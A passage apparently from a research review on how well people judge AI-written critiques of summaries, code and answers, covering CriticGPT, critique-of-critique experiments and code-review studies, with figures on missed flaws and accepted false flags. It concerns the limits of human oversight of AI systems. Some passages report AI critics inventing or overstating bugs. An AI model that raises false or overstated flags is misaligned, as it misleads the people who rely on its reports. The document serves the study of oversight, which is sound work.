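Sound items can be hard to find. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of warning labels on AI-generated images, needed posts that used such images to make true claims. Fact-checking sites had too few, so the researchers rewrote the captions of false posts to make the claims true.

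In the example, accepting every flag without judging any would catch 70 flaws but mark 450 sound programs as flawed. The judges avoid 270 of those false alarms but miss 10.5 of the flaws. Judges don't always improve on the machine. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, people answered two-choice questions after talking to a language model. They were right 71% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

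### Common shortcuts

Few experiments meet all these conditions, usually because of cost. The usual shortcuts can bias the result in either direction.

When a study uses only planted flaws, the researchers know where the flaws are, but they also decide how hard they are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors when a rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four, so the overall rate depended on how many errors of each size were planted. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder to catch and more severe than those raters had already noticed in ordinary model-written code.

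Some planted flaws are also not really flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used AI to insert methodological flaws into proposals for machine-learning experiments, and had people with graduate-level training check 210 of the results. The checkers considered 166 valid. They often rejected the others because the altered design seemed a legitimate alternative. An item can also contain a real flaw that nobody planted, and a critic who points it out may be scored as raising a false flag.

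Some studies include no false flags, so researchers can't calculate F, and a careful judge looks no better than one who accepts everything. The checkers in *Tampered ML* first compared two versions of a proposal without knowing which had been altered, then saw the intended flaw and ruled on it. This resembles a comparison of finding and judging, but no flags were deliberately false, and Ebadian and colleagues state that they were auditing their data, not measuring unaided performance. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, included a condition that simulated a tool that correctly identified every important issue. That condition can show what a perfect critic would contribute, but not how developers would handle an imperfect one.

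A researcher who counted every accepted flag as correct would credit the judges in our example with about 240 discoveries, though only about 60 would be real. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that people in their experiment might sometimes accept invalid critiques, so they arranged a separate validity check for part of their data.

Giving only the assisted group extra time or opinions makes the comparison unfair, because a second look finds more flaws even without a critic. If three reviewers each find 30% of the flaws independently, together they find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, almost as many as one reviewer with the original critic. The three would wrongly condemn about 128 sound programs between them, compared with about 202 for the assisted reviewer. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so three of them would probably find fewer than 66%. Still, a fair test gives the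 unaided group the same number of looks and the same time. McAleese and colleagues ran a control of this kind by having contractors reconsider, with or without a critique, answers that others had rated flawless.

When the raters being tested also decide which flaws are real, the errors they share can go undetected. Raters who all learned Python 2 might accept the false flag about rounding in `average`, record it as true, and appear to have made no mistake. Raters may also favour their own work. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated critiques based on their own bug descriptions more generously than independent raters did. When no objective test exists, researchers can at least check whether their result holds under different rules for deciding which flaws are real, as *EduPanel* did with five rules.

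### The FindTheFlaws datasets

Better experiments need items whose flaws experts have already identified, and these are expensive to produce. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers and arguments, some sound and some flawed, on difficult questions. The counts below include only samples that the experts considered unambiguous and ready to use.

| Dataset | Subject | Contents | Samples |
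|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Model-written answers with experts' descriptions of the errors | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Correct step-by-step solutions, and flawed ones written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Model-written step-by-step solutions, some correct and some flawed | 190 |
| Python650 | Programming | Model-written arguments for and against programs, with experts' notes | 1,266 |
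| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Model-written solutions that experts labelled sentence by sentence | 372 |

Models made the errors in Adversarial MedQA without being prompted to. Elsewhere, researchers prompted models to introduce many of the flaws, and experts then reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. The labels for the science and mathematics solutions identify the first error. In CELS, a sentence counts as correct or flawed only if a majority of the experts who labelled it agreed.

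These labels let researchers test separately whether someone can tell that an answer is flawed and whether they can name the flaw. A clinician working alone named the recorded error in 34% of the flawed medical answers. An AI model decided whether each description matched the experts' description, so some answers may have been counted as misses because of differences in wording or emphasis.

Python650 comes closest to testing how well people judge flags, because an argument against a correct program is in effect a false flag. Experts scored 0.98 when deciding whether programs were correct and 0.89 when deciding whether arguments about them were accurate. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The two scores aren't directly comparable because F1 depends on the mix of items, so the lower score on arguments doesn't establish that the expected advantage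 of judging is reversed. Half of the programs were correct, while only about a third of the arguments were accurate. Someone who approved everything would score 0.67 on the programs and 0.51 on the arguments.

The dataset also includes about 300 arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. Experts identified the recorded problem in only 26% of these. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed with one another about these arguments, so some may have no single correct diagnosis.

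The other datasets don't include false flags. Researchers could turn an expert's note into a true flag and write a false flag for a step or sentence that the experts considered sound.

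## Experiments with model-written critiques

People who check summaries or short programs report more real flaws when a model suggests some. Saunders and colleagues showed this for summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues found something similar for code in 2024. Neither experiment measured how often people accept true flags (H) or false ones (F), so the improvement could come from a good critic, good judges or both. Wen and colleagues compared the difficulty of the tasks more directly in 2025, but their participants answered multiple-choice questions instead of judging flags. All three studies used models that are weak by today's standards.

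### Eight suggestions per summary

In the summary experiment, contractors worked with passages of about 1,500 to 3,000 words, each with a question and a summary that answered it. Saunders and colleagues used three summaries for each question. Their model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one as an honest attempt and one to mislead. The misleading summary had a serious flaw that was hard to spot, such as contradicting an obscure part of the passage or leaving out an important detail.

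Other contractors then listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed. The critiques appeared with the model's estimates of their helpfulness, highest first. Contractors could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it.

Contractors who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took about as long overall. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though they found more major ones too. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied. They also judged model-written summaries more harshly, finding something to criticise 78% of the time instead of 54% and giving an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

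To check that people hadn't just accepted bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues went back to the people who had written the misleading summaries and knew which flaws they had planted. These writers looked for their own flaw in each list of criticisms and judged whether the other criticisms were valid. The last row below is calculated from the two above it.

| Misleading summaries | Working alone | With critiques |
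|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The percentages in the first row each have a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The second row is reassuring because the critiques hardly changed the share of criticisms that were valid. But the lists also grew longer, and about one in three of the additional criticisms was invalid.

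The contractors clearly didn't accept every critique. They saw up to eight and listed fewer than one and a half flaws per summary. These numbers don't show how many of the critiques they passed over were correct.

### Why people still missed most planted flaws

Even with critiques, contractors missed 55% of the planted flaws. The model may never have raised these flaws, in which case a better critic would help. Or the contractors may have rejected critiques that correctly identified them, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on human judges. Saunders and colleagues don't report how many misses were of each kind, but their results limit the possibilities.

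Let r be the share of planted flaws that the model's critiques raised, and h the share of those raised flaws that contractors then listed. If contractors found 27% of the flaws that the model didn't raise, just as they did when working alone, then

45% = r × h + (1 − r) × 27%

Many combinations satisfy this equation:

| Planted flaws the model raised (r) | Raised flaws that contractors listed (h) |
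|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 100% | 45% |

So the results are compatible with a poor critic and nearly perfect judges, or with a perfect critic whose true flags people mostly ignored. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques that contractors saw and descriptions of the planted flaws, so someone could find out by matching the critiques to the flaws.

Several details suggest that the critic was at least part of the problem. In an earlier trial, contractors listed an average of 0.74 flaws working alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, so critiques beyond the first four were still useful. The critiques could also be repetitive. In one published sample, a summary describes the family of a woman called Noël Oakeshott, and six of the model's eight critiques concern her children, so the judge sees only two or three different possible flaws.

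In another early test, people judged which of two summaries was better, and the combined opinion of five unassisted people counted as the correct answer. Critiques written by humans made individuals significantly more accurate, so the judges could evidently use good critiques. Critiques written by the model produced only a small improvement, within the range of chance.

Some evidence also suggests that judging was not especially easy. When contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. In another published sample, a contractor marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful and "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. The contractor may have been carefully distinguishing an optional improvement from a real omission, or the difference may be noise.

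Saunders and colleagues also attached quotations from the passage to the critiques. Contractors found no more flaws with the quotations, but they saved almost a minute on a task that took about six minutes. Highlighting wording shared by the critique and the passage saved nearly as much time. The quotations seem to have helped people find the right place in the text without changing their conclusions.

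### CriticGPT and its human partners

Summaries of short passages are fairly easy to check, so a critic can give only limited help. McAleese and colleagues chose a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT, and trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do it.

McAleese and colleagues wanted planted bugs that neither people nor models would notice immediately. They gave the contractors who planted the bugs access to an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but the request made the bugs noticeably subtler, even for the research team.

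The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and look things up in manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the brevity of the human reviews, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

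In the team condition, a reviewer started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add others. Reviewers often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often edited them or added their own. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

One of CriticGPT's reviews shows the kind of claim its human partner had to judge. The program under review was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked this by testing whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT objected that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. This is easy to confirm, because `/safedir_old/notes.txt` starts with `/safedir` but lies outside the folder.

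CriticGPT also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, and warned of possible vulnerabilities. The program does open files this way, but read-only access is usually safer. A reviewer who confirmed the description against the code could easily accept the warning too. McAleese and colleagues comment that CriticGPT found a real vulnerability in the program but overstated the other problems.

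The main team results come from code with naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had noticed. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone.

If the reviewers had deleted many true flags about serious bugs, the team reviews would probably have been less comprehensive than CriticGPT's, unless the reviewers added enough comments of their own to compensate. So H was probably fairly high for serious bugs. F was between 0% and 100%, because reviewers removed some invented bugs but kept others. A more exact estimate would require counting the true and false flags that reviewers kept.

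According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the assisted person's review to the unassisted person's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It doesn't mean that assisted people caught 60% of the bugs or were 60% more accurate. OpenAI also acknowledges that contractors sometimes make rating mistakes after seeing bugs that a model invented.

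### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly.

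The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had identified a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that CriticGPT hadn't filtered. The filtered answers may have been worse, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at noticing flaws.

Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic identifies problems in 250 of them. Contractors confirm a serious problem in 24% of those, or 60 answers. Suppose also that a second look at all 1,000 without critiques would find 60. In this example, the critic saves people from rereading 750 answers but finds no more flawed answers than a second reader would. If the critic had identified problems in all 1,000 answers, the same 24% would be 240 flawed answers instead of 60.

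A fairer test would take only the answers in which the critic flagged a problem and show the critique to a random half of the readers. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of reading the critique. Researchers would still need to establish which problems were real, because the 24% is an acceptance rate and includes any false flags that persuaded the contractors.

### Judging without an answer key

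McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to rate critiques of code with a known bug and gave them a description of the bug. The contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a critique mentioned the bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. When they had ordinary low-rated code and no such description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

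Someone with the description only has to decide whether two statements refer to the same bug. A person supervising an AI system has no such description and must judge from the code itself whether the flag is true. McAleese and colleagues mention this difficulty as one reason for planting bugs, since contractors may struggle to check an obscure claim in a critique.

The finding that CriticGPT catches more planted bugs than people do is fairly reliable, because raters knew what to look for. The counts of nonexistent bugs reported in critiques are less so, because raters couldn't be given a list of every possible false claim and had to judge each one themselves.

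McAleese and colleagues ran one test with objectively correct answers. They collected difficult problems from programming competitions, each with one solution that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of both solutions and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed to spot the bugs. They had generated many solutions to each problem to get one that worked, but only one critique of each solution. If so, the failure was the critic's and not the contractors'. But the contractors also couldn't run code, which would have been the easiest way to confirm that a flagged bug was real, so they might have struggled even with a better critic. This was an early version of the critic, and the researchers expected that more capable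 versions might succeed.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues tested whether judging becomes easier as people move further from the original problem. They recruited 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The sets covered English reading, Chinese reading, high-school mathematics, puzzles about sequences of figures, and reasoning questions from China's civil service examination.

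Wen and colleagues randomly assigned people to levels and set a limit of 20 minutes per question. At the first level, a participant answered a question and explained why. At the second, another participant saw two such answers, wrote a critique of them and chose an answer. At the third, a participant saw the question, both answers and two critiques, wrote a critique of the critiques and chose an answer.

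Their instructions include an example question from a Chinese reading test that asks which option does not illustrate the value of traditional crafts. One option mentions medical pottery. A participant points out that the passage mentions pottery only for everyday household use, and quotes the phrase. A judge of that critique only has to compare two short phrases, while the participant had to check every option against the passage to write it.

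Accuracy rose at each level on all five sets. In mathematics it went from 66% to 82.5% and then 90.6%. However, people at the higher levels could also use other people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with groups that had put in about the same total effort. They count a critique of critiques as five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. They compare it with a majority vote among five answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers.

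| Accuracy (%) | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service questions | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

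Most of the apparent advantage of critiques of critiques disappears when they are compared with a vote among three critiques. The remaining lead is equivalent to 2.6 questions in mathematics, 1.7 in figure puzzles and less than one in each of the other three sets. With 64 questions, each is worth about 1.6 percentage points, and the standard error of a 90% score is nearly four points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The lead over a vote among five answers is larger in most sets, ranging from one question in figure puzzles to between five and six in mathematics.

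Wen and colleagues also compared people with a "naive" vote, which counted the answers chosen at all the earlier levels, to show that people added something beyond those answers. This is a weak test at the first level of critique because there are only two earlier answers. If they differ, one is picked at random, so on average the vote is no more accurate than a single answer. The comparison is more informative at the next level, where there are four votes. The naive vote got 81% of the mathematics questions right there, compared with 90.6% for the people who judged the critiques.

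Two of the sets also had a third level of critique. Accuracy rose to 67% in English and 94% in mathematics, again one to three questions better than the best vote with similar effort. Participants became more confident at each level. Their average time fell from 18 minutes to 10 in Chinese reading but barely changed in mathematics.

Even if these gains are real, they are gains in answering test questions, not in judging flags. A participant who finds both critiques of a mathematics answer confusing may solve the problem independently and choose the right option. Another may accept a critique that contains a false claim but favours the right option. Both score a point, so the results can't be used to calculate H or F. They show that people answer test questions better after reading others' attempts and criticisms, which is useful to know but could be true even if critiques were quite hard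 to judge.

### When AI writes the critiques

Experiments in which a human judges an AI's work are more relevant to supervision. Wen and colleagues tested this with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the participants. The model wrote answers, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques. A person then judged the model's output at one of these levels and chose an answer.

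In the table, the figures in brackets show how many percentage points the person scored above or below the AI output they were judging. Someone who deferred to the AI would get a difference of about zero.

| Human accuracy (%) | Working alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 (+7.0) | 56.3 (+8.6) | 54.7 (+3.9) |
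| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 (+5.5) | 70.3 (+8.6) | 65.6 (+1.6) |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 (+7.0) | 67.2 (+5.5) | 64.1 (−0.8) |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 (+1.6) | 64.1 (−1.6) | 71.9 (+3.9) |

People did much better than they had alone, but they could have gotten most of that improvement by copying the AI. They also usually scored higher than the output they were judging, by up to five or six questions out of 64. This suggests that people can sometimes correct a system that is better than they are at the task.

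In three of the four rows, people got one to three fewer questions right when judging critiques of critiques than when judging critiques. In the last row they got five more right, after doing slightly worse at the level before. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that another level of criticism helps or harms, so they don't support the hope that the task keeps getting easier.

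Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This was sensible because they wanted the model's answers to vary, but it removed the questions a supervisor would need the most help with, those on which every AI answer is wrong and no critic has a correct answer to defend.

### Stronger critics, and people's rulings on them

Critics have improved considerably since these experiments. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Its successor at OpenAI can read a project's whole codebase and run the code. The team found that these abilities helped a reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

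Recall can also be high outside programming. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He didn't measure how many false positives the systems produced.

As a critic's recall rises, the number of flaws caught depends more on how well people judge its claims. If a critic flags 71 of 100 flaws, a person who accepts half of its correct flags catches about 36 flaws that way, and a person who accepts 90% catches about 64.

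*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that ready-made flags save effort. Annotators who assess machine translations normally mark each error themselves and then score the translation. When a program marked likely errors in advance, the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. Annotation quality stayed the same, and the researchers found little automation bias. This is evidence of saved time more than of improved accuracy. Translation errors are also easy to judge, because the marked passages are short and the original text is beside them.

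The evidence on whether people agree about critiques is less encouraging. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques and answers that a model had revised. Pairs of students agreed on 73.5% to 79.5% of the comparisons between revised answers, but only 58.5% to 63% of those between critiques. If critiques were generally easier to judge than the work itself, more agreement about the critiques would be more likely. However, the students were choosing the critique they preferred, and two people can prefer different critiques while agreeing that both are true.

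Training can reduce such disagreement. The annotators in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) rated critiques of plans for behavioural experiments and compared notes over several rounds. For critiques that alleged a structural error, their agreement rose from a weighted kappa of 0.48 in the third round to 0.77 in the fourth (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement). So at least some of the initial disagreement came from unclear standards rather than unverifiable flaws, but most people who judge an AI's critiques won't have had four rounds of practice.

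Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) used an AI system that assessed students' work and suggested feedback. In interviews, they said that it caught mistakes they had overlooked, and that they went back and checked when it disagreed with them. They also noticed that when it made errors, it tended to be too strict. A judge who knows this can demand more evidence for a criticism than for praise. But these are the teaching assistants' impressions, and they couldn't have reported any false flags they mistook for real flaws.

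Other forms of help have had varied results. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, half of the participants first saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Debate may do better in some settings. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

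*EduPanel* shows how well experts could tell good AI output from bad, though the output was ratings of teaching videos rather than flags. They gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct rating 77% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, that is a d′ of about 1, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when the AI was right. Similarly, a true flag can have no effect if the judge believes it but doesn't change the verdict.

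## Code review and bug reports

Many software teams practise code review, in which a second programmer reads each change to a program before the team adopts it. This is a natural setting for measuring how many flaws people find without help (D). It should also be a good one for judging flags, because a judge who doubts a claim can often run the program. In experiments, reviewers miss many flaws but keep nearly all the true flags they receive. They do much worse with claims about code that are plausible but wrong.

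### What reviewers find on their own

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of whom worked in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The participants knew only that the study concerned code review. The researchers had planted one of two security vulnerabilities in the code, both caused by a failure to check what users entered. One version put text from the user straight into a database command, a mistake called SQL injection that appears in textbooks and that most programmers have heard of. The other version let a user enter a negative number and benefit from it.

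After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was or where. Those who had missed it could then look again.

| Planted vulnerability | Reviewers | Found unaided | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

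A bare warning gives no location, no demonstration of the flaw and only the vaguest type, so people still have to do the whole search. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it after the warning, probably because they could run through the vulnerabilities they knew. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it. The other 45 still couldn't name the vulnerability, even though they knew there was one in the 145 lines of code.

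Eight participants who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code for the vulnerability they were warned about. Others had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't sure it was a real problem until they got the warning. For them, the warning changed how much evidence they needed. It might have done the same for someone unsure about sound code, but the experiment couldn't test this because every program was vulnerable.

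The experiment also had no group that looked again without a warning, so the second look alone may account for some of the extra discoveries. It probably doesn't account for many, since nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look.

*Less is More* (2022), a later experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, had a proper comparison group. In it, 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The code had two planted vulnerabilities: it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered unsafe. Some reviewers received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. Two further groups were told this and also given a security checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a shorter one tailored to the code.

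| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

D therefore depends heavily on what people think they are looking for. If an experiment gave one group a flag about the logged password and the other group no instructions, a short instruction could have produced most of the improvement attributed to the flag. The comparison is fair only if the unaided group knows what kind of flaw matters.

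The checklists made no significant difference, although both included questions relevant to the planted vulnerabilities. A checklist question resembles a flag that gives a flaw's type but not its location, except that the reviewer isn't told the flaw is present. More than half of the reviewers with the tailored checklist still missed the logged password.

Many of those who missed the use of MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. They may well have read the line that named MD5 without seeing anything wrong, so a flag that only pointed to the line wouldn't have helped them. They would have needed an explanation of why MD5 is unsafe and a reason to believe it.

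### When a tool reviews the code first

Reviewers who find half of the flaws or fewer leave many for a critic to catch. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the experiment with 29 developers mentioned earlier, compared reviewers who had a critic with reviewers who didn't. The developers completed 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs, 24 in each of three conditions. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across the programs. Most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that didn't match the code, and the rest were bugs.

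In one condition, developers worked alone. In another, they started with a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the third, they started with a review that described every planted flaw and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers it was automated.

| | Working alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
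| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws reported | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines discussed, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

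H was close to 100% with the complete review, but that review contained no false flags, so the result can't show whether developers judged the comments or simply trusted them all. The comments were also kept unless a developer deleted them, even if the developer never considered them. Keeping a comment is therefore weaker evidence of a judgement than answering "true" or "false".

ChatGPT's review didn't help developers report more of the planted flaws. It covered 42% of them on average, leaving 58% for the developers to find. If developers kept every correct comment about a planted flaw, they needed to find only about 14% of the remaining flaws to reach 50% of the total. If they deleted those comments as often as they deleted others, they needed to find about 28% of the remaining flaws. Both estimates are rough because they combine an average with a median, and ChatGPT may have missed the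 harder flaws. Still, both are well below the 50% that developers found when working alone.

The likely reason is that people focused on the lines the automatic review had flagged. Developers who started from a supplied review mostly discussed those lines, while developers working alone commented on a wider range, and different people noticed different problems. The example in the section on measurement therefore looks optimistic in assuming that judges find 30% of the flaws a critic misses, the same share as they find unaided. The researchers suggest having people review the code first and read the automatic review afterwards, which would keep it from narrowing their search but save no time.

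Developers didn't save time even with the complete review. They had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. In the table, developers with help took longer on average, but with so few reviews, the differences weren't statistically significant.

The experiment can't show how developers handled false flags because the researchers never established which of ChatGPT's comments were false. Developers deleted about a fifth of the comments. If a fifth were false, the developers could have deleted exactly those, or they could have deleted comments at random. Two outside developers rated the comments only for severity, on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6.

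Some of those additional issues could hardly be false. In one, ChatGPT called a method's logic sound but suggested that it "might benefit from comments". It also missed a planted bug that made the program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16). A developer who keeps the suggestion about comments and never notices the bug has judged the flagged issue acceptably but still produced a poor review.

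### Judging claims that may be wrong

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured how often 86 Python programmers accepted false assertions. An assertion is a condition, written in code, that should hold at a certain point in a program. If it doesn't hold, the program stops with an error. The assertions in this experiment described what must be true of a function's result.

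Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, and decided whether each assertion was correct. The researchers told them to assume the functions were correct. Some assertions came with an explanation in English.

One function takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. With slightly simplified names, an incorrect assertion about it reads:

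```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The right-hand side keeps each value in list `a` that is also in `b` and occurs exactly once in the result, then sorts the values it kept. The second condition does not remove repeats in `a`, although it looks like a check for them. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from `a`, because 1 occurs once in the result, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and fails. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was incorrect.

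Overall, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their balanced accuracy was 61.5%, and their d′ was about 0.6, compared with about 1 for the experts who assessed AI ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel*.

Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy either. People took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

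Results varied widely between functions, which the average does not show. Kaufman and colleagues report separate results for five functions, chosen because people did much better on one version of the assertion than on the other, or about equally well on both. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Rejected the incorrect assertion | Balanced accuracy |
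|---|---|---|---|
| `common` (the example above) | 92% | 10% | 51% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% | 47% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% | 79% |

For the first three functions, people mostly accepted both versions or rejected both, and did no better than chance. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but the pattern is unlikely to be noise.

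Ten other programmers judged assertions about these functions while thinking aloud. Assertions tended to be easier to judge when people could compare them with the function's description clause by clause. For example, one participant noticed that an assertion about `any_int` left out a requirement that all inputs be whole numbers. The incorrect assertion about `common` seems to contain every required clause, so comparing clauses doesn't reveal the error.

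An example on which the assertion fails would have exposed the flaw. Participants came up with such an example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they thought an assertion was wrong. But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected the assertion and used the example to confirm their suspicion, so they rarely discovered a problem this way. Being given such an example helps judges partly because they don't have to suspect a flaw first.

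### Assertions and flags

An assertion resembles a flag in that an AI makes a specific claim about a program and a person decides whether it is true. The person can check the claim against the program and its description.

One run can confirm a flag such as "this fails on an empty list", but it can only refute an assertion, because an assertion has to hold for every input. Correct flags with good witnesses should therefore be easier to accept than correct assertions were in this experiment.

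The result for incorrect assertions is harder to set aside. To reject one, participants had to find a flaw in a line of code that nobody had flagged, so the 49% is in one sense an unaided detection rate for very short pieces of work. But judging a false flag that has no witness is the same task, because judges have to find the flaw in the critic's reasoning without being told where to look. The experiment suggests that people do this poorly even when the claim fits on one line.

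Participants were no more accurate with an English explanation of the assertion than without one, even when the explanation was exact. They were significantly less accurate when it left out part of what the assertion required than when it was exact. For instance, an incomplete explanation of an assertion about `common` mentioned that the result must be sorted and drawn from both lists but not that it must contain no repeats. With incomplete explanations, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with none, and they were more confident. Critics usually explain their flags in English too, and a smooth explanation that omits a condition may be more persuasive than no explanation.

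Kaufman and colleagues took assertions from earlier research with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and dropped the trivial ones. About half of those shown were incorrect. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

### How often critics flag correct code

The harm from people's weakness at judging false claims depends on how many they see. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether each program met its written requirements. They sometimes asked only for a yes or no, and sometimes also asked the model to explain a "no", or to explain it and fix the code.

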